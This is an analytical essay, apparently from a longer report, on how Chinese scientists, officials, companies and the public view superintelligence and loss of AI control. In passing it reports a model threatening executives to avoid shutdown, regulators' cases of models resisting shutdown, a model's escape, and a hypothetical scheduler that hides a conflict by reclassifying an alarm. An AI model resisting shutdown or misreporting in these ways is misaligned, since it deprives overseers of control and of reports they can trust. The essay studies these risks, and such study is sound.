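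This anecdote is about one man's guess, and he may have been joking, but it agrees with what Sheehan told ChinaTalk about the tests companies must run before releasing a model. He said the overwhelming majority of the testing time goes to political and social content, because regulators want their existing censorship system to work for AI too. He also thought the Party might one day take AI-enabled cyberattacks as seriously as it now takes forbidden speech.

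There is much less evidence of suppression. Hu Jiaqi, a Chinese campaigner who believes that technology could destroy humanity, says that the authorities banned one of his books. Even if he is right, censors may have objected to something other than its warning about technology, and one ban would not amount to a policy.

The subject is not forbidden, since articles about it are still publicly available. But readers can't tell how many others have disappeared, because a deleted post leaves little trace and censorship instructions are usually secret. There may also be a limit that these writers have not tested. Zeng warned about a hypothetical machine and Guancha about an American one. Chen Yixin did write about danger to the Party, but he is a minister. An unknown blogger who argued that a particular Chinese company was about to build something the Party could not control would take a different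 kind of risk.

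## Scientists, economists and companies, and what surveys show

Three scientists have done much to bring warnings about superintelligence into Chinese institutions. Andrew Yao (姚期智), China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, runs Tsinghua University's College of AI. Zhang Yaqin (张亚勤), a former president of the search company Baidu, founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. Zeng Yi is the safety researcher whose interview appeared in *People's Daily* in January. None of the three is a dissident, and all work at state universities and academies.

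*PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, 2025) reports that Yao spoke of "existential risks" (生存性风险) in June 2025 and cited a model that sent threatening emails to company executives to avoid a shutdown. Zhang has compared AI to nuclear technology. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes him as saying that, given the choice, humankind might have done best never to discover uranium and radium.

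According to Guancha, Zeng told the World Peace Forum in July 2026 that nobody can build an AI that is mathematically certain to be safe. He concluded that AI should remain a tool that assists people and that they should never let it make decisions for them. Wen Ping called for the same thing in *Qiushi*, but Zeng does so because he thinks machines might replace people. His rule would be hard to follow, since even a spam filter decides which emails its user sees.

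### Five meetings and two petitions

Yao and Zhang founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety in October 2023 with the Western computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The group first met at Ditchley Park near Oxford, where its members warned that uncontrolled development could pose "unacceptable risks to humanity", according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. It has since met in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. Before the British government's AI summit in November 2023, Yao and other academics also called for compulsory registration of advanced systems, for instant shutdown procedures, and for developers to spend 30 per cent of their research budgets on safety.

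| Date | Text | Chinese signatories include | Main point |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Statement on extinction | Zhang Yaqin, Zeng Yi, Zhan Xianyuan | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a priority |
| October 2023 | First dialogue, near Oxford | Yao, Zhang | Governments must coordinate on safety research and governance |
| 2025 | Fourth dialogue, Shanghai | Yao, Zhang | Some systems can already undermine their makers' control, and tend to |
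| October 2025 | Statement on superintelligence | Yao, Zhang | Prohibit it until certain conditions hold |
| April 2026 | Fifth dialogue, London | Yao, Zhang | Prevent cyberattacks and biological misuse that AI makes easier |

The three names in the top row, out of more than 370 at the time, come from TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023). The point about undermining control comes from *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*, a copy of the dialogues' own website.

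The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) is the petition that Peng Fei raised with Zeng in *People's Daily*. Peng described it as a call for a pause, but it calls for a "prohibition" until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely and controllably and the public strongly supports building it. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* names Yao and Zhang Yaqin as signatories. It is unclear whether Zeng signed.

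A third Chinese name on the petition may be that of Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu, one of China's leading AI developers, but this has not been confirmed. The Future of Life Institute, the American non-profit that organised the petition, lists a "Peng Zhang" among the AI company executives who signed, but it doesn't give his company, and the name is very common.

The London meeting in April 2026 produced a different kind of document, focused on AI-driven attacks. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints the full text in Chinese and English. The signatories predict that within a year terrorists, criminals and even individuals with very few resources will be able to carry out some cyberattacks that only states can manage now. Near the end, they mention loss of control over increasingly autonomous systems as one of the "broader set of risks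 ahead".

They want governments and developers to agree, in a legal compact rather than through promises, on levels of hacking ability that would trigger tests and a delayed release. For example, if the compact set the level at breaking into three out of ten well-defended test systems, the release of a model that broke into four would be delayed, perhaps by 90 days, while defenders repaired the flaws it had found.

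Such a rule would burden many Chinese companies more than their American rivals. A company that publishes its model's weights cannot recall them, so it would need to be surer of the model's safety before release than a company that sells access to a closed model and can restrict its most dangerous functions later. The signatories say that delays matter most for open-weight models. Two of China's most prominent computer scientists have therefore asked for binding delays to the kind of release Chinese companies favour, and a leading state university has published the request.

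The emphasis on criminals may be partly tactical. Alvin Wang Graylin, one of four contributors to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), left July's World AI Conference in Shanghai convinced that Chinese authorities would not respond to proposals about loss of control, but he thought they might cooperate on keeping cyber, biological and chemical weapons from people who would misuse them. The scientists in London may have reached the same conclusion, or they may have thought, as they wrote, that misuse was the closer danger.

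### From advisers to official texts

The best-documented route into official language is the committee that issued the AI ethics norms of September 2021. The phrase "ensure that AI always remains under human control" first appeared in those norms. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor of public policy, headed the committee at the time, as Fu notes, and Zeng has a seat on it, according to SCAI's *Yi Zeng* (2025). Both worry about extreme risks. Xue signed the statements from the Beijing and Venice dialogues, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. Xi's 2023 initiative repeats the phrase exactly, using the same sixteen Chinese characters. He called for human control again at the Shanghai conference in July 2026, and he repeated the exact phrase when he met Trump in Shenzhen that November.

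That shows where the words came from, but not why the committee chose them. Nobody has published a record of who drafted the clause. It might have come from a committee member worried about runaway machines, or from a lawyer who wanted patients to be able to refuse a computer's diagnosis. There is less evidence for other routes.

| Advisers | Later official text | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|
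| Expert committee's norms, 2021 | Xi's initiative of 2023 and his remarks of 2026 | Identical wording |
| Venice dialogue on AI safety as a public good, 2024 | Xi on AI as a "public good", 2025 | Similar phrase, which Chinese diplomats already used |
| Yao on a model that resisted shutdown, June 2025 | TC260's cases of models that resist shutdown, September 2026 | Timing only; the drafters cite industry reports |
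| Zeng in *People's Daily*, January 2026 | Xi on preventing loss of control, July 2026 | Timing only |

Advisers also have a more formal channel in the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which debuted around the Paris AI summit of February 2025. It is a coalition of existing institutions and has no regulatory powers. The Carnegie Endowment says it exists to represent China abroad and advise the government at home. Its leaders say they have the government's support, which Carnegie finds credible, though the exact relationship is unclear. Yao, Xue and Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, are prominent in it. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) lists Yao, Xue and Zeng among CnAISDA's leaders and says all three have expressed concern about AI's deadly potential. MIRI is an American group that campaigns against building superintelligence,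 so it has an interest in finding allies in Beijing.

On 30 April 2026 Xue and Zeng spoke on Capitol Hill at an event on AI's existential risks, chaired by the American senator Bernie Sanders. Tsinghua University (2026) publicised it as a joint warning by scholars from the two countries. People in their position would be unlikely to speak about extinction abroad if Beijing objected strongly. Xue also advises the State Council, so at least one person with regular access to the cabinet takes the subject seriously. However, that access may not give him influence, and he advises on many other things.

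Concordia AI, the Beijing organisation whose staff analysed Xi's April 2025 remarks, has tried to turn the warnings into a procedure. Its risk framework covers misuse, loss of control, accidents and harm to society as a whole. It uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that a developer must not cross. In a hypothetical case, a developer might draw the yellow line at a model that can copy itself to another server when testers ask, and the red line at one that does so unasked and hides the copy. A regulator could adopt such rules without first deciding whether machines can have minds.

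Paul Triolo, another contributor to the conference report, describes a division of labour within China's safety network. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory builds tools for testing models, including a large evaluation platform called OpenCompass. Tsinghua works on international standards, and Zeng's Beijing institute has tests that extend to catastrophic and existential risks. TC260 appeared with these groups at workshops during the conference, so the people who write the governance framework do meet the people who worry about superintelligence.

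Triolo also finds little public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory can demand access to another company's model before release. The laboratory trains its own models, so it would be judging competitors. Its researchers also contributed to September's road map towards "The Last AI Built by Humans". An institute can reasonably study both self-improvement and safety, but a government that wanted an independent inspector would probably choose a different body.

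In the conference report, Graylin found loss of control "largely absent" from companies' priorities, whereas Triolo found a safety community that foreigners should take seriously. Both observations can hold because the worried people mostly work in institutes, while the people who train the leading models mostly work elsewhere. Graylin's prediction about the authorities has proved less accurate. Within about two months, TC260 had included models that resist shutdown in its framework, and the state broadcaster's account had listed serious loss of control as a subject for talks with Washington.

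### Scientists and economists who doubt the hype

Many influential Chinese experts think AI's promoters exaggerate. Mei Hong, a Peking University professor and former president of the China Computer Federation, complains that people take isolated successes out of context and promise too much. Sun Weimin, the CAC's chief engineer, said in April 2025 that large models were overhyped and still far from being real production tools. Regulators who share this view may still worry about later models, but they are unlikely to act quickly.

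Zhu Songchun calls the field "exciting on the surface, but chaotic when it comes to substance" and complains that large models have pushed basic research aside. He objects to his rivals' method rather than to the goal of building AGI. He runs the state-backed institute in Beijing that is trying to build it by another method, so he would benefit if funders agreed with him.

The economists whom Fu cites worry about growth and wages. Wu Xiaoying of Peking University compares AI to earlier computers, which firms bought in large numbers long before productivity statistics showed any gain. Cai Fang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences says that technological progress does not trickle down to employment, and Huang Yiping of Peking University points to factories that run with almost no workers. Wu fears that AI will add too little to productivity, while Cai and Huang fear that it will displace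 too many workers, and none of these concerns depends on AI resisting correction.

Xi has publicly taken up one of the sceptics' complaints. Tan Tieniu, a computer scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, warned in 2025 that provinces were duplicating one another's AI projects and would be left with bad debts. That July Xi asked officials whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and new energy vehicles. Many people were making the point by then, so Xi may not have got it from Tan. He has not spoken as pointedly or specifically about losing control of AI.

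Di Dongsheng makes the most sweeping attack on superintelligence in *China's AI Strategy*, a translated essay from September 2025. Di is a political economist at Renmin University who often talks to officials at the planning agency and the foreign ministry. He compares American developers to Daoists seeking immortality, and says they expect a general model to suddenly gain enlightenment and become a god. He compares Chinese AI to an old craftsman who improves steadily in the mine, the port and the hospital. He thinks capability may keep approaching the Americans' goal without ever reaching it. He predicts that the AI bubble will burst when investors realise this, probably before 2030.

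Di may be right about share prices, but a crash would not settle the argument. He compares AI to the internet bubble, and the internet went on to change the world after that bubble burst. AI progress can also level off above human ability. Di's evidence that some firms found programmers more efficient without AI dated quickly. Seven months later, the scientists in London wrote that leading systems could do in hours coding work that takes expert teams weeks.

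Di rejects the Americans' "singularity" but expects many of the changes it would bring. He expects robots to build and repair other robots, work to become a privilege, and humanity to split into people who control AI and people whom AI controls. This resembles the fully automated economy that worries Wang Shuixing. In an introduction to the essay's translation, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS calls Xi's belief that AI can fix China's problems "no less messianic" than the American faith.

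### Uranium or sunlight

Scientists who fear superintelligence often compare it to nuclear technology, as Zhang Yaqin does. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai of Shanghai Jiao Tong University argue in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Beyond the trap of the nuclear analogy", 2025) that the comparison misleads governments. The views they criticise include Bengio's call for controls on AI like those on nuclear technology and the UN secretary-general's proposal for an AI body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

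Their argument rests on three differences.

1. Nuclear technology came out of secret laboratories and has a few known uses. AI grows through openly shared research and has uses nobody can list in advance, so it spreads more like solar power.
2. Nuclear inspectors know what the danger is but not where it is hidden. With AI, neither inspectors nor developers know in advance what will go wrong, a condition the authors call "common ignorance" (共同无知).
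3. A central authority can guard against the spread of nuclear material, whereas countries already govern AI through many overlapping rules and bodies.

They add that the analogy turns AI into a security matter, which discourages open research and pulls money away from whatever technology comes next. They also object to treating China and the United States as new Cold War superpowers, because other countries now matter much more.

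The solar comparison suits the use of AI better than its creation. Anyone can run a small model on a laptop, but only a few organisations can train the most capable ones, and they need many thousands of advanced chips that inspectors could count. Controls on those chips would not affect small models run on laptops. If even developers cannot know what a new model will do, that is a good reason not to adopt nuclear rules wholesale, but an equally good reason to test the model carefully before publishing it.

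People in China still use the analogy. Several Chinese participants at the July conference told Graylin, unprompted, that they would like an international standard for safety testing in the style of the atomic energy agency. The London statement, which Yao and Zhang signed, warns that an AI catastrophe could do to the industry what Chernobyl did to nuclear power.

### Fudan's contract with superintelligence

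At the other extreme from Di, Yang Qingfeng and colleagues treat superintelligence as a practical problem that has already begun. In their Fudan report of July 2026, they write that superintelligence is turning from a technical fantasy into reality. They repeat Yang's case against the idea of smooth progress and reject the assumption that AI's risks can be sorted into levels. They also reject the belief that AI is a tool, calling it short-sighted and harmful because it hides the dangers of more powerful systems. This view contradicts *Qiushi*, although the report appeared under the name of a leading state university at a conference Xi opened.

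They think procedures like Concordia AI's work for ordinary AI but would fail for superintelligence. They describe a "spherical risk" (球状风险), which arises inside a person's relationship with a machine and gradually changes the person. The idea draws on the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk, who describes people as living inside shared spaces such as families and nations. Their main example is a lawsuit by an American father whose son formed an attachment to Google's Gemini chatbot and later killed himself. The case is very serious, but Gemini is not superintelligent, and the CAC's rules on companion chatbots already address this kind of harmful dependence.

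They propose that people and machines enter a kind of ethical contract. Software would detect "ethical friction" between them, suspend any action in dispute, and refer it to people for discussion. A logic with four values instead of the usual true and false would let the system record such a conflict without resolving it. At the ball-bearing plant, the scheduler would detect that the inspector's order conflicted with its output target, and then wait. But the scheduler avoided the shutdown by reclassifying the alarm so that no conflict appeared. The contract would work only with a machine that reported its conflicts honestly, and such a machine would already be fairly safe.

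In this report, restating the idea in Party vocabulary has visibly changed it. The authors say their approach to AI ethics ultimately serves the Party's goal of building a strong science and technology nation (科技强国), and they sort ethical issues by whether they hinder, fit in with or promote innovation. They put value alignment, the effort to give machines the goals people intend, in the middle group with privacy, as a problem that engineers can solve without slowing innovation. Many safety researchers consider alignment the hardest problem of all. The classification is also hard to reconcile with the authors' own claim that engineering cannot cope with superintelligence.

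### What the companies say they are building

Wu Yongming, Alibaba's chief executive, has named superintelligence as the company's final goal, beyond AGI. Alibaba has a commercial interest in the idea, since it sells computing power and customers who expect superintelligence will want a great deal of it. CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025) points to an NBC News report that presented Alibaba's position as a challenge to the idea that China cares only about practical uses. The petition that Yao and Zhang Yaqin signed a few weeks after that report calls for prohibiting what Wu wants to build. Neither Wu nor the two signatories seem to have suffered for their views.

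In July 2026 Tang Jie, co-founder of Zhipu (now called Z.AI), told employees that the company would spend two years on a "Touch High Project" to build AI systems that can improve themselves, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Mint (2026). He also promised "extreme safety governance", including billions of dollars for research into how AI makes its decisions. Even two billion dollars would be more than six times what ChinaTalk says the state put into its AI megaproject. Tang was describing a plan to his own staff, and outsiders cannot yet check whether the company has spent the money.

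The two halves of Tang's plan may conflict. Money helps only if it speeds up understanding models as much as it speeds up building them. Suppose researchers study one model at a time and need six months to work out how each reaches its decisions. If a new model appears every four months, after two years they will have understood four of six. If self-improvement cuts the interval to one month, they will have understood four of 24.

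DeepSeek also aims at AGI. Graylin reports that it is now partly state-owned, has no conventional business model and depends on the expectation of state support. It plans to keep publishing its weights. It is also moving towards models that handle images and sound as well as text, because it thinks AGI requires them. If Graylin is right, the state owns part of a company whose declared aim goes well beyond the word "explore" in the Five-Year Plan. However, he does not say how large the stake is, and the state has many reasons other than AGI to support a national champion.

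Graylin's broadest finding is that Chinese laboratories define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work", not as something conscious or godlike, and see it as one long-term goal among several. He thinks the difference causes misunderstanding between the two countries. The finding comes from his conversations at one conference, and he doesn't say how many laboratories he asked or who answered. Staff who meet a foreign visitor have reason to sound modest. The finding also leaves out Wu, who has publicly set a goal beyond AGI.

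The contrast with America is smaller than it looks, because OpenAI's charter has long used a similar and, if anything, more ambitious definition of AGI: highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Human work also includes AI research, so a system that could do all the work of Z.AI's engineers could design its own successor, which is how an intelligence explosion would start. The Chinese definition suits Party theory because it treats AGI as a very good instrument of labour and avoids the question of consciousness, but it does not make such a system safer.

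Laboratories told Graylin that they treat safety mainly as compliance with the rules. Several people argued that American chip restrictions make this worse, because a company short of computing power will test less thoroughly. The argument has some merit, since a test that uses 3,000 chip-days takes a tenth of a month's computing at a laboratory with 1,000 chips and only a hundredth at one with 10,000. But Chinese companies also have commercial reasons to want the restrictions lifted, and they could use any extra chips for training instead of testing.

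### Too weak to be dangerous

Some Chinese engineers think the existential threat from AI is a problem for richer laboratories. Mint describes researchers who trail the Americans by months or more and see the threat as distant. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab told the paper that Americans may see more dangerous things because their models are further ahead.

Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, made the same argument in public on 17 September 2026, days after the American calls to slow down. *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet*, in The Standard, quotes him as saying that American companies may perceive a kind of risk that Chinese ones cannot. He concluded that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they could feel the risks too, while balancing development and risk.

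Xu's premise is reasonable. A weak model cannot do much harm even if its goals are wrong, as in the example of the hospital with the waiting list, and developers learn a good deal from dangers they can observe. But his conclusion does not follow, because if risk appears only when a model becomes powerful, developers who hurry towards that point will be less prepared when they reach it. The London statement gives the opposite advice, to prepare "before capabilities emerge, rather than after".

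His premise was also partly out of date, because Kimi K3's escape in August had already shown some of the behaviour that alarmed the Americans. Xu would profit if developers took his advice, because Huawei is China's main domestic supplier of the hardware for training advanced models and cannot make enough to meet demand.

### What Chinese people think

Good surveys of Chinese opinion on superhuman AI are scarce. Fu writes that scepticism is the "prevailing consensus" among experts and cites a survey by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, in which most experts took a negative view of large language models. The Center for Long-term AI, whose founding director is Zeng Yi, according to Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng*, published the survey on 12 March 2023. Fu gives no sample size, question wording or percentages. The experts may have meant that the models were dangerous,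 useless or a bad investment, and each view would call for a different policy. Fu acknowledges that they replied before any Chinese company had released a chatbot.

A survey by Zeng's centre may have attracted people who already worried about the distant future of AI. If 100 worried researchers and 900 unworried ones receive a questionnaire, and half the first group replies but only a tenth of the second, 50 of the 140 replies will come from worried researchers. They would make up 36 per cent of the replies but only 10 per cent of the people asked.

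*Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024) reports full results from a survey of 60 people in China and 52 in Germany. Respondents rated statements such as "In 10 years, AI supervises our private life". The scores are averages, and negative scores mean lower perceived risk or value.

| In 10 years, AI … | Perceived risk, China | Perceived risk, Germany | Overall value, China | Overall value, Germany |
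|---|---|---|---|---|
| raises our standard of living | 0.0% | −33.3% | 71.4% | 28.6% |
| is influenced by an elite | 35.9% | 54.9% | −7.7% | −35.3% |
| supervises our private life | 40.0% | 72.7% | −25.0% | −63.6% |
| is misused by criminals | 100.0% | 40.0% | −50.0% | −46.7% |

The Chinese participants were much keener on higher living standards and less troubled by surveillance than the Germans, but far more worried about criminals. The last result is suspicious, because an average of exactly 100 per cent would normally require everyone to give the highest rating. Perhaps only a few people rated that statement. Sixty people are also too few to represent China. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way on a yes-or-no question.

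These answers show that people can be enthusiastic about a technology and afraid of what others will do with it. Such optimism is a real opinion, but it distorts the results when people who like AI in general choose the optimistic answer to a question about extinction that they have never thought about. A careful researcher would ask separately whether superhuman AI is likely, when it might come, and whether people could still switch it off.

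Censorship probably distorts some answers more than others. Chinese media discuss extinction by machine openly, so a respondent has little to fear from calling it possible. The statement "the government could not control such a machine" is more sensitive. Social scientists sometimes get around this by asking people only how many statements on a list they agree with. One group of 500 might see four harmless statements, and another 500 the same four plus the sensitive one. If the first group agrees with 2.10 statements on average and the second with 2.45, about 35 per cent of people accept the sensitive statement. If only 15 per cent admit to it when asked directly, about 20 per cent are hiding their view. With groups of this size, the estimate could easily be ten points off.

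Researchers can also study what people publish, though so far the evidence is mostly quotations. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* collects statements by scholars and officials and concludes that an "influential minority" of Chinese scholars worry about existential risk, while officials worry about illegal information. That seems right, but quotations cannot show how large the minority is or whether it is growing.

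Word counts alone would be an unreliable measure of interest in superintelligence, because someone would have to read the articles to see how they used the term. Suppose Chinese newspapers printed 200 articles containing 超级智能 ("superintelligence") in 2025 and 600 in 2026. The subject would seem to have tripled in importance. But if 350 of the later articles merely reported President Trump's new name for AI, only 250 were about superintelligence, a rise of a quarter. If the total number of articles on AI also doubled, from 10,000 to 20,000, the share about superintelligence fell from 2 per cent to 1.25 per cent.
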